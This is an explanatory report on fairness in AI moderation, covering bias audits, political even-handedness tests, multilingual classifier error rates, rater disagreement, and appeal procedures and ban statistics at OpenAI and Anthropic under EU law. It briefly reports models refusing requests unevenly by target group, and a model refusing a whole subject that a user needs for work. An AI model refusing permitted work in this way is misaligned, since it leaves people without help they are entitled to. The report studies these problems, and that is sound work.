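The dialect result is less certain than it looks from the number of sentences, because Haq and Saldías used only one instruction per dialect and wrote each one with a language model's help. The African American English version began with "Yo", so the models may have reacted partly to its informality. Completing a sentence is also very different from asking for medical advice.

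The group a request targets can also affect whether a model refuses it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests most often when the religious target was Jews or Muslims, and that refusal rates were among the lowest when the target was Americans, Canadians or the French. The way to fix that gap is to refuse more of the harmful requests about groups such as the French, because refusing fewer requests about the other groups would also make treatment equal but would produce more abuse.

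### Political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies paired testing to politics. Anthropic sent six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Claude graded both itself and its competitors, but GPT-5 agreed with 92% of its even-handedness grades on a sample. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Claude and GPT-5 differed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

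OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, written with five political slants for each topic. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and emotionally charged liberal questions led to more biased replies than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias.

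That last figure is only partly reassuring, because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one reply in 1,000 answered a politically slanted question, the overall figure would be only 0.01% even if a tenth of those replies were biased.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans, rather than AI judges, rate replies on 20 divisive issues. The raters didn't know which model had written each reply. The table shows their average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

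| Reply | People on the liberal side | People on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Grok's default replies were the most balanced, but only because liberals liked them less than the other models' replies. Conservatives liked them no more than GPT-5.4's. Telling GPT-5.4 to give each side a paragraph made its replies just as balanced, and both groups liked them more than Grok's.

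Even setting aside the newer models, these results don't contradict Anthropic's high scores, because a model can argue either side equally well on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question. Approval is also an imperfect measure of fairness. On abortion, conservatives approved much less of the balanced reply than of one that took their side, because some objected to including the other side at all. Stray and colleagues chose issues about values, since approval from both sides wouldn't make a false claim fair.

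Most of this evidence comes from US politics in English, which may be a poor guide to other languages. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, language accounted for 62% of the variation that wasn't due to wording, and the choice of model for only 12%. An AI judge rated 14.5% of the study's paired arguments as uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. The researchers used a single translation of each phrase, so some of the language effect may come from the translations.

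### How many cases does it take to find a gap?

A company needs to compare error rates between groups to see how it treats its real users. Paired tests can't show this, because real users differ in many ways at once.

In this invented example, a company wrongly penalises 0.5% of harmless users in group A and 1% in group B. It checks 1,000 randomly chosen harmless users from each group and finds 5 errors in A and 10 in B. That looks like double the rate, but such small counts vary a lot by chance. The usual test divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

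z = (0.010 − 0.005) ÷ √(0.0075 × 0.9925 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 1.3

Here 0.0075 is the error rate in the two samples combined, and 0.9925 is the share without errors. By convention, researchers treat a difference as established when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| Harmless users checked in each group | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | z |
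|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 4.1 |

The difference is clear in the larger samples. With samples of 1,000, the company would miss it about three times in four, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very little evidence that its decisions were fair. The company would need about 4,700 users from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

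Checking 20,000 users at five minutes each would take more than 200 eight-hour shifts. The company can avoid most of that work by rechecking only the users it penalised, since only they can have been wrongly penalised. If it penalised 300 of the 10,000 users in each group, it could recheck those 600 cases and divide each group's errors by the number of harmless users in that group. This doesn't find missed violations, and it fails if the second reviewers misread the same dialect that the first reviewers misread. Counting successful appeals can't replace the recheck, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those the company has wronged.

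An organisation that compares many groups will find differences between them by chance, even if it serves them all equally well. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Detecting a language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

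#### Why overall accuracy hides the gap

If group B makes up 5% of users in the invented example, the company treats 99.475% of all harmless users correctly. Bringing group B's error rate down to group A's would raise that figure to only 99.5%. Hardly anyone watching the overall score would notice the unfairness or its correction.

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt and audited a published classifier for harmful TikTok videos and found a similar problem. The classifier's accuracy was between 94% and 97% for clips in Vietnamese, in English and in no identifiable language. But it wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 harmless clips with no identifiable language (17%), compared with 4 of the 46 harmless English clips (9%). The 8-point gap could easily be chance, since the higher rate comes from only two mistakes.

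Subasi and Chudziak found firmer evidence of unequal treatment earlier in the process. The classifier reads only the first 64 pieces of text from each clip. It splits Vietnamese differently from English, so it reads a smaller share of a Vietnamese clip. Subasi and Chudziak could test this on every clip, not just the harmless ones. A company with few confirmed errors could likewise check whether reviewers on its panels spend less time on cases in some languages or see less of the conversation.

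Companies often can't make these comparisons because they don't know which group a user belongs to. The TikTok clips had no demographic labels, and Subasi and Chudziak chose not to guess them because guesses can introduce biases. They could compare languages only because they saved a label that the original software had calculated but didn't keep. A chatbot company can usually identify a user's language, but it won't reliably know their race or religion unless it asks, and many people would reasonably refuse to answer. It could instead invite volunteers to give this information for an audit, and keep their answers from the reviewers who judge their cases.

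### Which languages and groups do moderation systems fail?

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, so the same group can be subject to both too much moderation and too little.

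Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors for five open systems in 11 languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. These are the results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a model released in 2025 that screens requests to chatbots.

| Language | Harmless lookalikes flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
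| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% |

A company that reported only false positives would conclude that it treated Hindi speakers best, even though the model missed most of the hate in their language. Using a larger model doesn't reliably fix this. Qwen3Guard 8B was far better than a much smaller version at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in most languages, but it was barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

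The test sentences were deliberately difficult, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. Qwen3Guard also wasn't built to moderate hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, so they have an interest in finding faults in existing systems. However, they used public test sets that others can check.

### Whose judgement counts?

An error rate depends on who decides what counts as an error. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. In 2022, Sap and colleagues reported that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate this dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, so a classifier trained on their labels would learn both mistakes.

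Google researchers and colleagues built the set of 350 rated chatbot conversations that Oesterling and colleagues later used to study disagreement (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). They recruited Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds, and kept 104 after removing careless raters. The raters' majority label differed from the safety experts' label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%.

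A company would therefore get a much stricter standard from those experts than from a majority of the public. That doesn't show which group was right, because the experts may have noticed dangers that the public missed or applied company rules that the public didn't share. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, so ordinary chats would probably cause less disagreement.

More recent studies suggest that a rater's background usually matters less than the content. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them borderline. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give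 higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, while annotators' demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%. But a small average effect can hide large effects in particular cases. Reviewers' backgrounds may matter a great deal for a joke in a dialect that only one of them speaks, even if they hardly matter for a request for help building a bomb.

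Giving AI judges different identities doesn't avoid the problem. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested models with left-wing and right-wing personas. With left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 8B labelled more content as hate speech, whichever political group the content targeted. Whoever writes the personas therefore also chooses how strict the judge will be.

### Do the usual remedies work?

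A three-person panel can't represent a population. If 10% of users speak a dialect and the company picks panel members at random, 73% of three-person panels will include nobody who speaks it. Sending cases in that dialect to people who know it makes more sense than trying to make each panel representative.

Members of a minority may also stop voicing their views. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) studied a system in which users rate one another's moderation notes. Contributors with minority views increasingly rated notes as the majority did, perhaps because the system penalised disagreement. A company that scores its reviewers on how often they match the majority could cause the same drift. Private first votes would help only if the company also stopped penalising reviewers for dissent.

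Reporting results separately by group is the most useful remedy, since the others can't be evaluated without it. The report should give both kinds of error and the number of cases behind each rate. Reporting alone doesn't correct anything, and a dozen cases are too few to draw a conclusion about a group.

Blind review, which hides a user's identity from reviewers, can also hide context they need to judge fairly. A name or photograph should rarely affect a decision, but dialect can change how a post should be read. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, people who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. Without that label, they would still have seen the unfamiliar grammar but not the explanation for it.

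*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence for AI judges. Naming the dialect reduced the differences in a model's confidence when it rated each tweet separately. Bias was worse when models compared two dialects directly, so an AI judge should probably grade the two answers in a paired test one at a time. For both human and AI judges, a sensible rule is to hide details that don't affect a message's meaning and explain those that do.

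Repeat review tests whether similar cases get similar decisions. Suppose a company gives 200 closed cases to new panels without revealing the original results, and the new panels make the same decision in 170 of them, or 85%. If most of the 30 reversals are suspensions that the new panels would not have imposed, the panels have different standards. If most involve one language, the company may also be treating users of that language unfairly. It can test this directly by giving two panels the same file with only the user's name changed.

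Giving reviewers their old cases again tests each person's consistency, but researchers rarely do it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported checking whether people gave the same item the same label twice.

Some inconsistency will remain in the hardest cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people judged which of two AI models had made the better moderation decision in disputed cases, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.27). Organisations can reduce inconsistency by using panels for the cases most likely to divide reviewers. *Venire* (2024) describes software that predicts these cases for Reddit moderators. On a large set of comments, sending a third of cases to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set from Reddit, 60% of cases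 had to go to panels to achieve this.

### When equal error rates and identical rules conflict

A company can apply the same rule to everyone and still make more mistakes about one group. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested flags any text that scores above 0.5. Its typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It flagged 42% of the harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese, but missed 54% of the hateful ones in French and only 25% in Portuguese.

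Using the same rule for both languages is hard to defend here, because the same score means different things in each. Setting a different threshold for each language would be fairer, but this classifier distinguishes hateful from harmless sentences so poorly that no threshold would work well.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the evidence is equally strong in both groups. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 users, and in both, half of the people who write a certain kind of suspicious message are dangerous. The company suspends everyone who writes one.

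| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who write a suspicious message | 20 | 40 |
| Dangerous users among them | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless users among them | 10 | 20 |
| Share of suspensions that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all harmless users suspended | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Everyone with the same evidence gets the same decision, and a suspension is equally likely to be wrong in either group. Yet a harmless member of group B is twice as likely to lose their account. The company could equalise that risk by letting a random half of group B's suspicious users keep their accounts, but this would also let 10 dangerous people keep theirs and would treat users differently because of their group.

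Better evidence would help both groups. If the company let users explain themselves before suspending them, and half of the harmless ones convinced it, the rate of wrongful suspension would fall to 0.5% in group A and 1% in group B. Group B's rate would still be twice as high, but this is better than equalising the rates by suspending more harmless members of group A.

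## How do users appeal, and how often do they win?

Users banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can appeal through an online form. Neither company promises detailed reasons, a deadline or a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. Anthropic reversed about one ban for every ten appeals it received in the first half of 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of how many of its bans are mistakes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports but none for bans or appeals.

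### From the notice to the result

At OpenAI, an appeal usually starts with an email from the company. OpenAI "may notify" users of its reasons when it acts against them, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). The email should contain an appeal link. Users who can't open the email can use a web form, and those who lost access without receiving an email have to contact support by chat.

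OpenAI asks for the account's identifiers, any relevant context, the suspected time of any break-in, and details of any unfamiliar charges. Some users therefore win an appeal by showing that an intruder wrote the messages, even though the reviewer judged the messages correctly.

Users can appeal a warning in the same way, according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*. An appeal may be worthwhile because an unchallenged mistake could count against the user later. OpenAI's report for 2024 describes software that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings automatically and may close accounts after repeated misuse.

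Anthropic's users appeal a ban by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, a member can click a button to request a review. Users contest a warning by email.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the appeal | "Our team" | The Safeguards team |
| Deadline | None ("as promptly as possible") | None ("as soon as we can") |
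| A different reviewer | Not promised | Not promised |
| Detailed reasons for the result | Not promised | Not promised |
| Getting data out after a ban | Request through a privacy portal, according to support staff | Download after logging in, with limits for some violations |

The lack of reasons probably does the most harm, because users can't answer an accusation they haven't been told. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a forum user reproduced a notice whose only stated reason was "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies". If the nurse had received that notice, she might have defended her ward rotas in her appeal and never mentioned the sedative.

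Companies have a reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would help a scammer avoid detection next time. But a company could name the rule and give the date of the conversation that broke it without revealing how the classifier works. For the nurse, "your messages about a sedative on 3 March" would have been enough.

Access to old chats matters for the same reason. Anthropic lets all banned users download their data, but may limit what they get depending on the violation. Withholding data makes sense if the file contains abuse images or instructions for a weapon, but it is harder to justify when the dispute is over an ambiguous message and the user needs the rest of the conversation to explain it.

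If reviewers have no deadline, even a successful appeal can come too late to help. Someone who needs the service to finish a job this week gains little from getting the account back in two months. Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are slower than normal after a recent launch, but doesn't say how long they normally take.

### Contesting a refusal or a harmful answer

OpenAI's appeal pages cover warnings and action against accounts, but a user who thinks the model was wrong to refuse a question has no comparable procedure. The user can add context, ask again or give the answer a thumbs-down. That is usually enough for a single refusal, since the user still has the account and another attempt takes seconds. These options are less useful if the model refuses a whole subject that the user needs for work.

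Users contest a harmful answer by reporting it, but the report may not result in any action. When CCDH tested OpenAI's European form, the only reply it received offered no way to take the matter further.

Social media users in the European Union are in a stronger position to appeal than chatbot users. If they report a post and the platform leaves it up, they can challenge that decision inside the company and then take it to an outside body. Someone who receives a private answer from a chatbot has no clear equivalent, although they may be in more danger than someone who scrolls past a post.

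### The mistaken suspensions of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended an unknown number of accounts by mistake. According to the status updates copied in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the company first announced at 1:26 pm that it was investigating an unspecified problem. Just under two hours later, it confirmed that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended".

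It marked the incident as resolved at 4:09 pm, but five hours later it was still finding affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, after restoring the accounts it had identified and emailing their owners. The updates don't give the cause or the number of accounts.

A support employee later gave the date as 5 July on OpenAI's forum, apparently by mistake. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) covers a separate problem on 25 June but mentions only cancelled subscriptions. Some users say that OpenAI also suspended them that day, which the notice neither confirms nor rules out.

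In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained on the forum that after the June mistake, OpenAI restored users who had waited but not those who had appealed early and lost. Madbaron received a quick rejection and concluded that no person had read the appeal. Support then replied that it couldn't override a final decision.

OpenAI's employee disputed this, saying that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspensions and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. Madbaron's guess that the ban came on a Thursday fits that account, because 5 June was a Friday. Outsiders can't tell whether the ban had nothing to do with the mistake or the fault began before OpenAI noticed it.

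In *Account Deactivated*, another user, rvarella, reported receiving a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection. An employee suggested appealing again, and rvarella replied that the system didn't allow it. The employee later wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the result stood and that OpenAI couldn't say more about the decision.

These complaints don't prove that OpenAI wrongly banned either person, since people who deserved their bans also have a reason to blame a well-known fault. The staff replies are better evidence about the procedure. They show that support staff can't reopen a final decision, and that employees gave different advice about whether a second appeal was possible.

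A final decision is reasonable when the user has had a fair hearing and nothing has changed since. A mass error changes the situation because the company now knows its system was unreliable. It should find every account the fault affected, including those whose owners have already lost an appeal, and have someone review the doubtful ones again, so that users aren't worse off for having appealed promptly.

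#### Does a person read the appeal?

OpenAI's report for 2024 states that "a human agent" reviews appeals against account closures. It doesn't specify how long the agent spends, what they see or whether they made the original decision.

Users in 2026 complain of template replies. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, someone who had paid for ChatGPT for more than three years wrote that every appeal brought only an automated response. The user can't tell from the email whether OpenAI has stopped having people review some appeals or whether a person made the decision and then sent standard text, as large companies often do.

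The speed of a reply is slightly better evidence of whether a person reviewed the appeal. A reply within a minute or two leaves little time for anyone to read an account's history, though a human reviewer could reject an obvious case that quickly. A reviewer who sees only the software's verdict may also simply accept it because of automation bias.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the share of appeals that a person decided and the typical time spent on each. In its reply to an individual appeal, it could also confirm that a person had read the relevant conversation. It could do both without revealing how it detects violations.

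### What rights does European law provide?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some protections that the companies don't promise, but its strongest appeal rights probably don't cover bans over private chats. The Act's rules depend on the kind of service. A hosting service stores information for its users. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public, as a social network does.

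According to the headings of the *Digital Services Act*, its articles on internal complaints (Article 20) and outside dispute bodies (Article 21) apply only to online platforms. Article 17, on statements of reasons, applies to all hosting services.

Article 17 requires a company to give users clear and specific reasons for a restriction, including an account suspension, when it believes their content is illegal or breaks its terms. The company must explain the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. It doesn't have to give these explanations for high volumes of deceptive commercial content, such as spam.

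Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain after learning of a decision. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The complaint system must be electronic and free, according to *Obligations for providers of online platforms* by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't be made by automation alone.

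Article 21 lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body can't force the platform to change its decision.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such a decision if, for example, the decision is necessary to carry out a contract with that person. In that case, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

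| Right | What the user can get | Does it cover a ban over private chats? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 17 | Specific reasons | Probably, if storing the chats makes the chatbot a hosting service |
| DSA Article 20 | A free internal complaint that software can't decide alone | Probably not, because the chats aren't public |
| DSA Article 21 | Review by an outside body, without binding force | Probably not, for the same reason |
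| GDPR Article 22 | Human review and a chance to respond | Yes, if software alone made the decision and its effects are serious enough |

#### Is a chatbot a host, a platform or neither?

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type. They also think that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, make it partly an online platform. Their argument is plausible but not settled, because it depends on treating search engines as hosts, and they acknowledge that legal scholars disagree about how to classify search engines.

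If this interpretation is right, the same user could have different rights in two disputes. Suppose a teacher publishes a custom GPT for practising French, and OpenAI removes it from the public store. That looks like a platform's decision, so Articles 20 and 21 should apply. If OpenAI closes the teacher's account over a private conversation, the teacher probably has to rely on Article 17 and the GDPR.

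The companies' own reports don't specify exactly which services and decisions the DSA's appeal rules cover. In its 2025 report, OpenAI lists ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface among the services covered, alongside search, custom GPTs, its developer forum and the video tool Sora. It says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but the report doesn't specify which. Anthropic's overview doesn't list the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA.

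A challenge under the GDPR doesn't depend on whether a chat is public, but it raises two other questions. The first is whether software alone made the decision. OpenAI could cite its statement that trained agents typically identify the violations that lead to account closure. That defence would be weaker if an automated system added up the violations and closed the account without anyone considering the whole case, and weaker still if a fault caused a mass suspension.

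A court would also have to consider how serious the effect is, looking at what the person lost and how easily they could replace it. Losing a free account used for recipes probably isn't serious enough, but losing a paid account that contains years of work, as rvarella claimed to have done, might be.

Language can also limit the value of these rights. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page asks people to write in English. If they write in another language, the company uses translation tools and replies in English. If a user in Slovakia disputes the meaning of a Slovak joke, the reviewer may therefore read only translations of the joke and the user's explanation.

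#### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the EU placed ChatGPT in the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act as a "very large online search engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold for that tier is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI puts the number for ChatGPT's search feature at about 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

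The designation doesn't by itself give banned users a new right to appeal, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms. To use those articles, a banned user needs a ruling that the relevant part of ChatGPT is a platform. That part wouldn't have to meet the 45 million threshold, since the articles also apply to platforms far below it, with an exception for small companies.

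Such a ruling might give users a better appeal against a ban but make it harder to hold OpenAI responsible for a dangerous answer. Platforms have some legal protection from liability for what their users post. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the platform label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content, which OpenAI merely hosted.

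The designation could still help indirectly. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, which could include wrongful suspensions. Independent auditors will check its compliance, and approved researchers will be able to request data that might show whether some groups lose their accounts unfairly.

It is unclear how far this reaches beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The Next Web expects most conversations to fall outside the designation, but noted that the Commission hadn't yet published the full decision. Even under the broader reading, users would get a generally safer system but no hearing in their own cases.

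### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic has published the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals for every half-year since July 2024. The percentages below come from its rounded totals, so the smaller ones are approximate.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned as a share of appeals | Overturned as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
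| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while successful appeals grew about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change alongside the figures.

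Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or a single faulty rule could have produced thousands of wrongful bans that were easy to reverse. Alternatively, Anthropic may have become more willing to give users another chance. The first two explanations would mean that the bans had become worse, while the third would mean that the appeals had become better.

The mix of bans may have changed too. In its reports for the first two periods, Anthropic mentions only breaches of its usage policy. From the report for July to December 2025 onwards, it also mentions breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have changed what it counts or only described the same thing more fully, so comparisons across the whole table are risky.

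The wider list also makes the figures a poor measure of how well Anthropic judges conversations. Someone who opens an account from a country where Claude isn't available can lose it without writing anything harmful. If Anthropic bans a traveller because it got their location wrong, then reverses the ban, that counts as a successful appeal even though no reviewer misread a chat. Anthropic doesn't break down bans or appeals by reason.

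#### Why the overturn rate isn't an error rate

The latest figures don't show how often bans are wrong. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.37% of the 11.4 million bans, but treating that as the error rate assumes that every user who didn't appeal was rightly banned. Some of them may not have known they could appeal, may have expected to lose or may have switched to another chatbot.

The alternative is to assume that Anthropic wrongly banned people who didn't appeal at the same rate as those who did. Applying the 10.6% success rate to all the bans gives about 1.2 million mistakes. This is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and someone who runs thousands of spam accounts is more likely to open new ones than to appeal each ban. But a fraudster might appeal every time he loses a valuable account, and a wrongly banned student who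 had used Claude only twice might not bother.

The number of wrongful bans depends on two things Anthropic doesn't publish, namely how many wronged users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed:

wrongful bans = successful appeals ÷ (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

The assumptions in the next table are invented, but all of them are consistent with the 42,000 successful appeals if each of those appeals corrected a real mistake.

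| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.5% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 2.4 million | 21% |

The last row shows that 1.2 million isn't an upper limit, because reviewers can reject a good appeal. The 0.37% figure isn't a firm lower limit either, since a company may restore an account because the user apologised or a thief had used it. The original ban may still have been reasonable on the evidence available.

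Timing also makes the success rate hard to interpret, because a user banned in June may appeal in July and win in August. Anthropic doesn't state whether it counts successful appeals by the date they were filed or the date they were decided. If 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the success rate among decided appeals would be 14%, not 10.6%.

A random sample would be far more informative than these calculations. Anthropic could pick 2,000 of its bans at random and have new reviewers judge each case without knowing that the user had been banned. If they found 1% of the bans wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 0.6% and 1.4%, assuming the reviewers were right. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 21 eight-hour shifts. Sampling each reason for a ban separately would be better still, so that mistakes about location didn't hide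 mistakes about self-harm or violence.

Judging by these totals, a company of Anthropic's size could afford to have a person read every appeal, though it couldn't easily have a person review every ban. Spending five minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 33 full-time reviewers over six months, while spending the same time on every ban would have taken roughly 950. Even at 20 minutes per appeal, the company would have needed about 130 reviewers.

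### Do social media users win more often?

Social networks reverse a much larger share of the decisions that users challenge. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaints between the DSA's first application and February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

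Success rates vary widely between platforms. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. The overall rate excludes Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but didn't report how many succeeded.

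These differences don't show that YouTube makes fewer mistakes than TikTok, or that SHEIN is wrong almost every time. A shop may remove a product until the seller uploads a missing safety certificate and then restore it, which would count as a reversal even if the removal was correct. YouTube's rate could be low because its first decisions are good, its reviewers are reluctant to change them, or many people send it hopeless complaints. It did suspend about 1.5 million users for manifestly unfounded complaints. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process.

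Anthropic's 10.6% reversal rate is close to YouTube's, but Anthropic's figures cover only bans, whereas most complaints on social media concern a single post or product. A fair comparison would need reversal rates for account suspensions alone.

#### Appeals Centre Europe

An outside body should provide a better test, because the company isn't judging its own decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies certified under Article 21, reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for users. It doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude.

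The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" for the user without judging who was right. When a user complains that a platform left something up, the centre can sometimes look at the public post instead.

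Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| Result | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| User wins by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| User wins after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform wins after review | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all cases, including those they won by default. In the 2,907 cases where the centre saw the content, they won 59%. Only the 59% figure reflects how the centre judged the platforms' decisions. The default wins are evidence of poor cooperation by the platforms.

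Mixing default decisions with reviewed ones has already produced misleading headlines. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the centre had ruled for users in more than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report. About two-thirds of those wins were defaults, so users won only about half of the cases the centre reviewed. Maynard found that outside bodies as a whole ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided in late 2025. That figure doesn't separate out default decisions, so it can't show how often the platforms were wrong.

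Success also depended on the kind of dispute:

| What the user contested | Cases reviewed with the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove content | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The 35% figure for suspensions is the closest comparison with Anthropic's bans, but a weak one. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and reviewed fewer than 3% of them. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the content. If they could find it more easily for clear violations, the 35% would understate how often users were right. The people who reach the centre are also unusually persistent. Maynard counted about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

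When the centre has the evidence, it can judge whether a suspension was justified, as it did in two TikTok cases. TikTok suspended a Dutch user for praising someone who threw a brick into a flat, and the centre agreed that the post promoted violence. TikTok also suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the penalty from the account.

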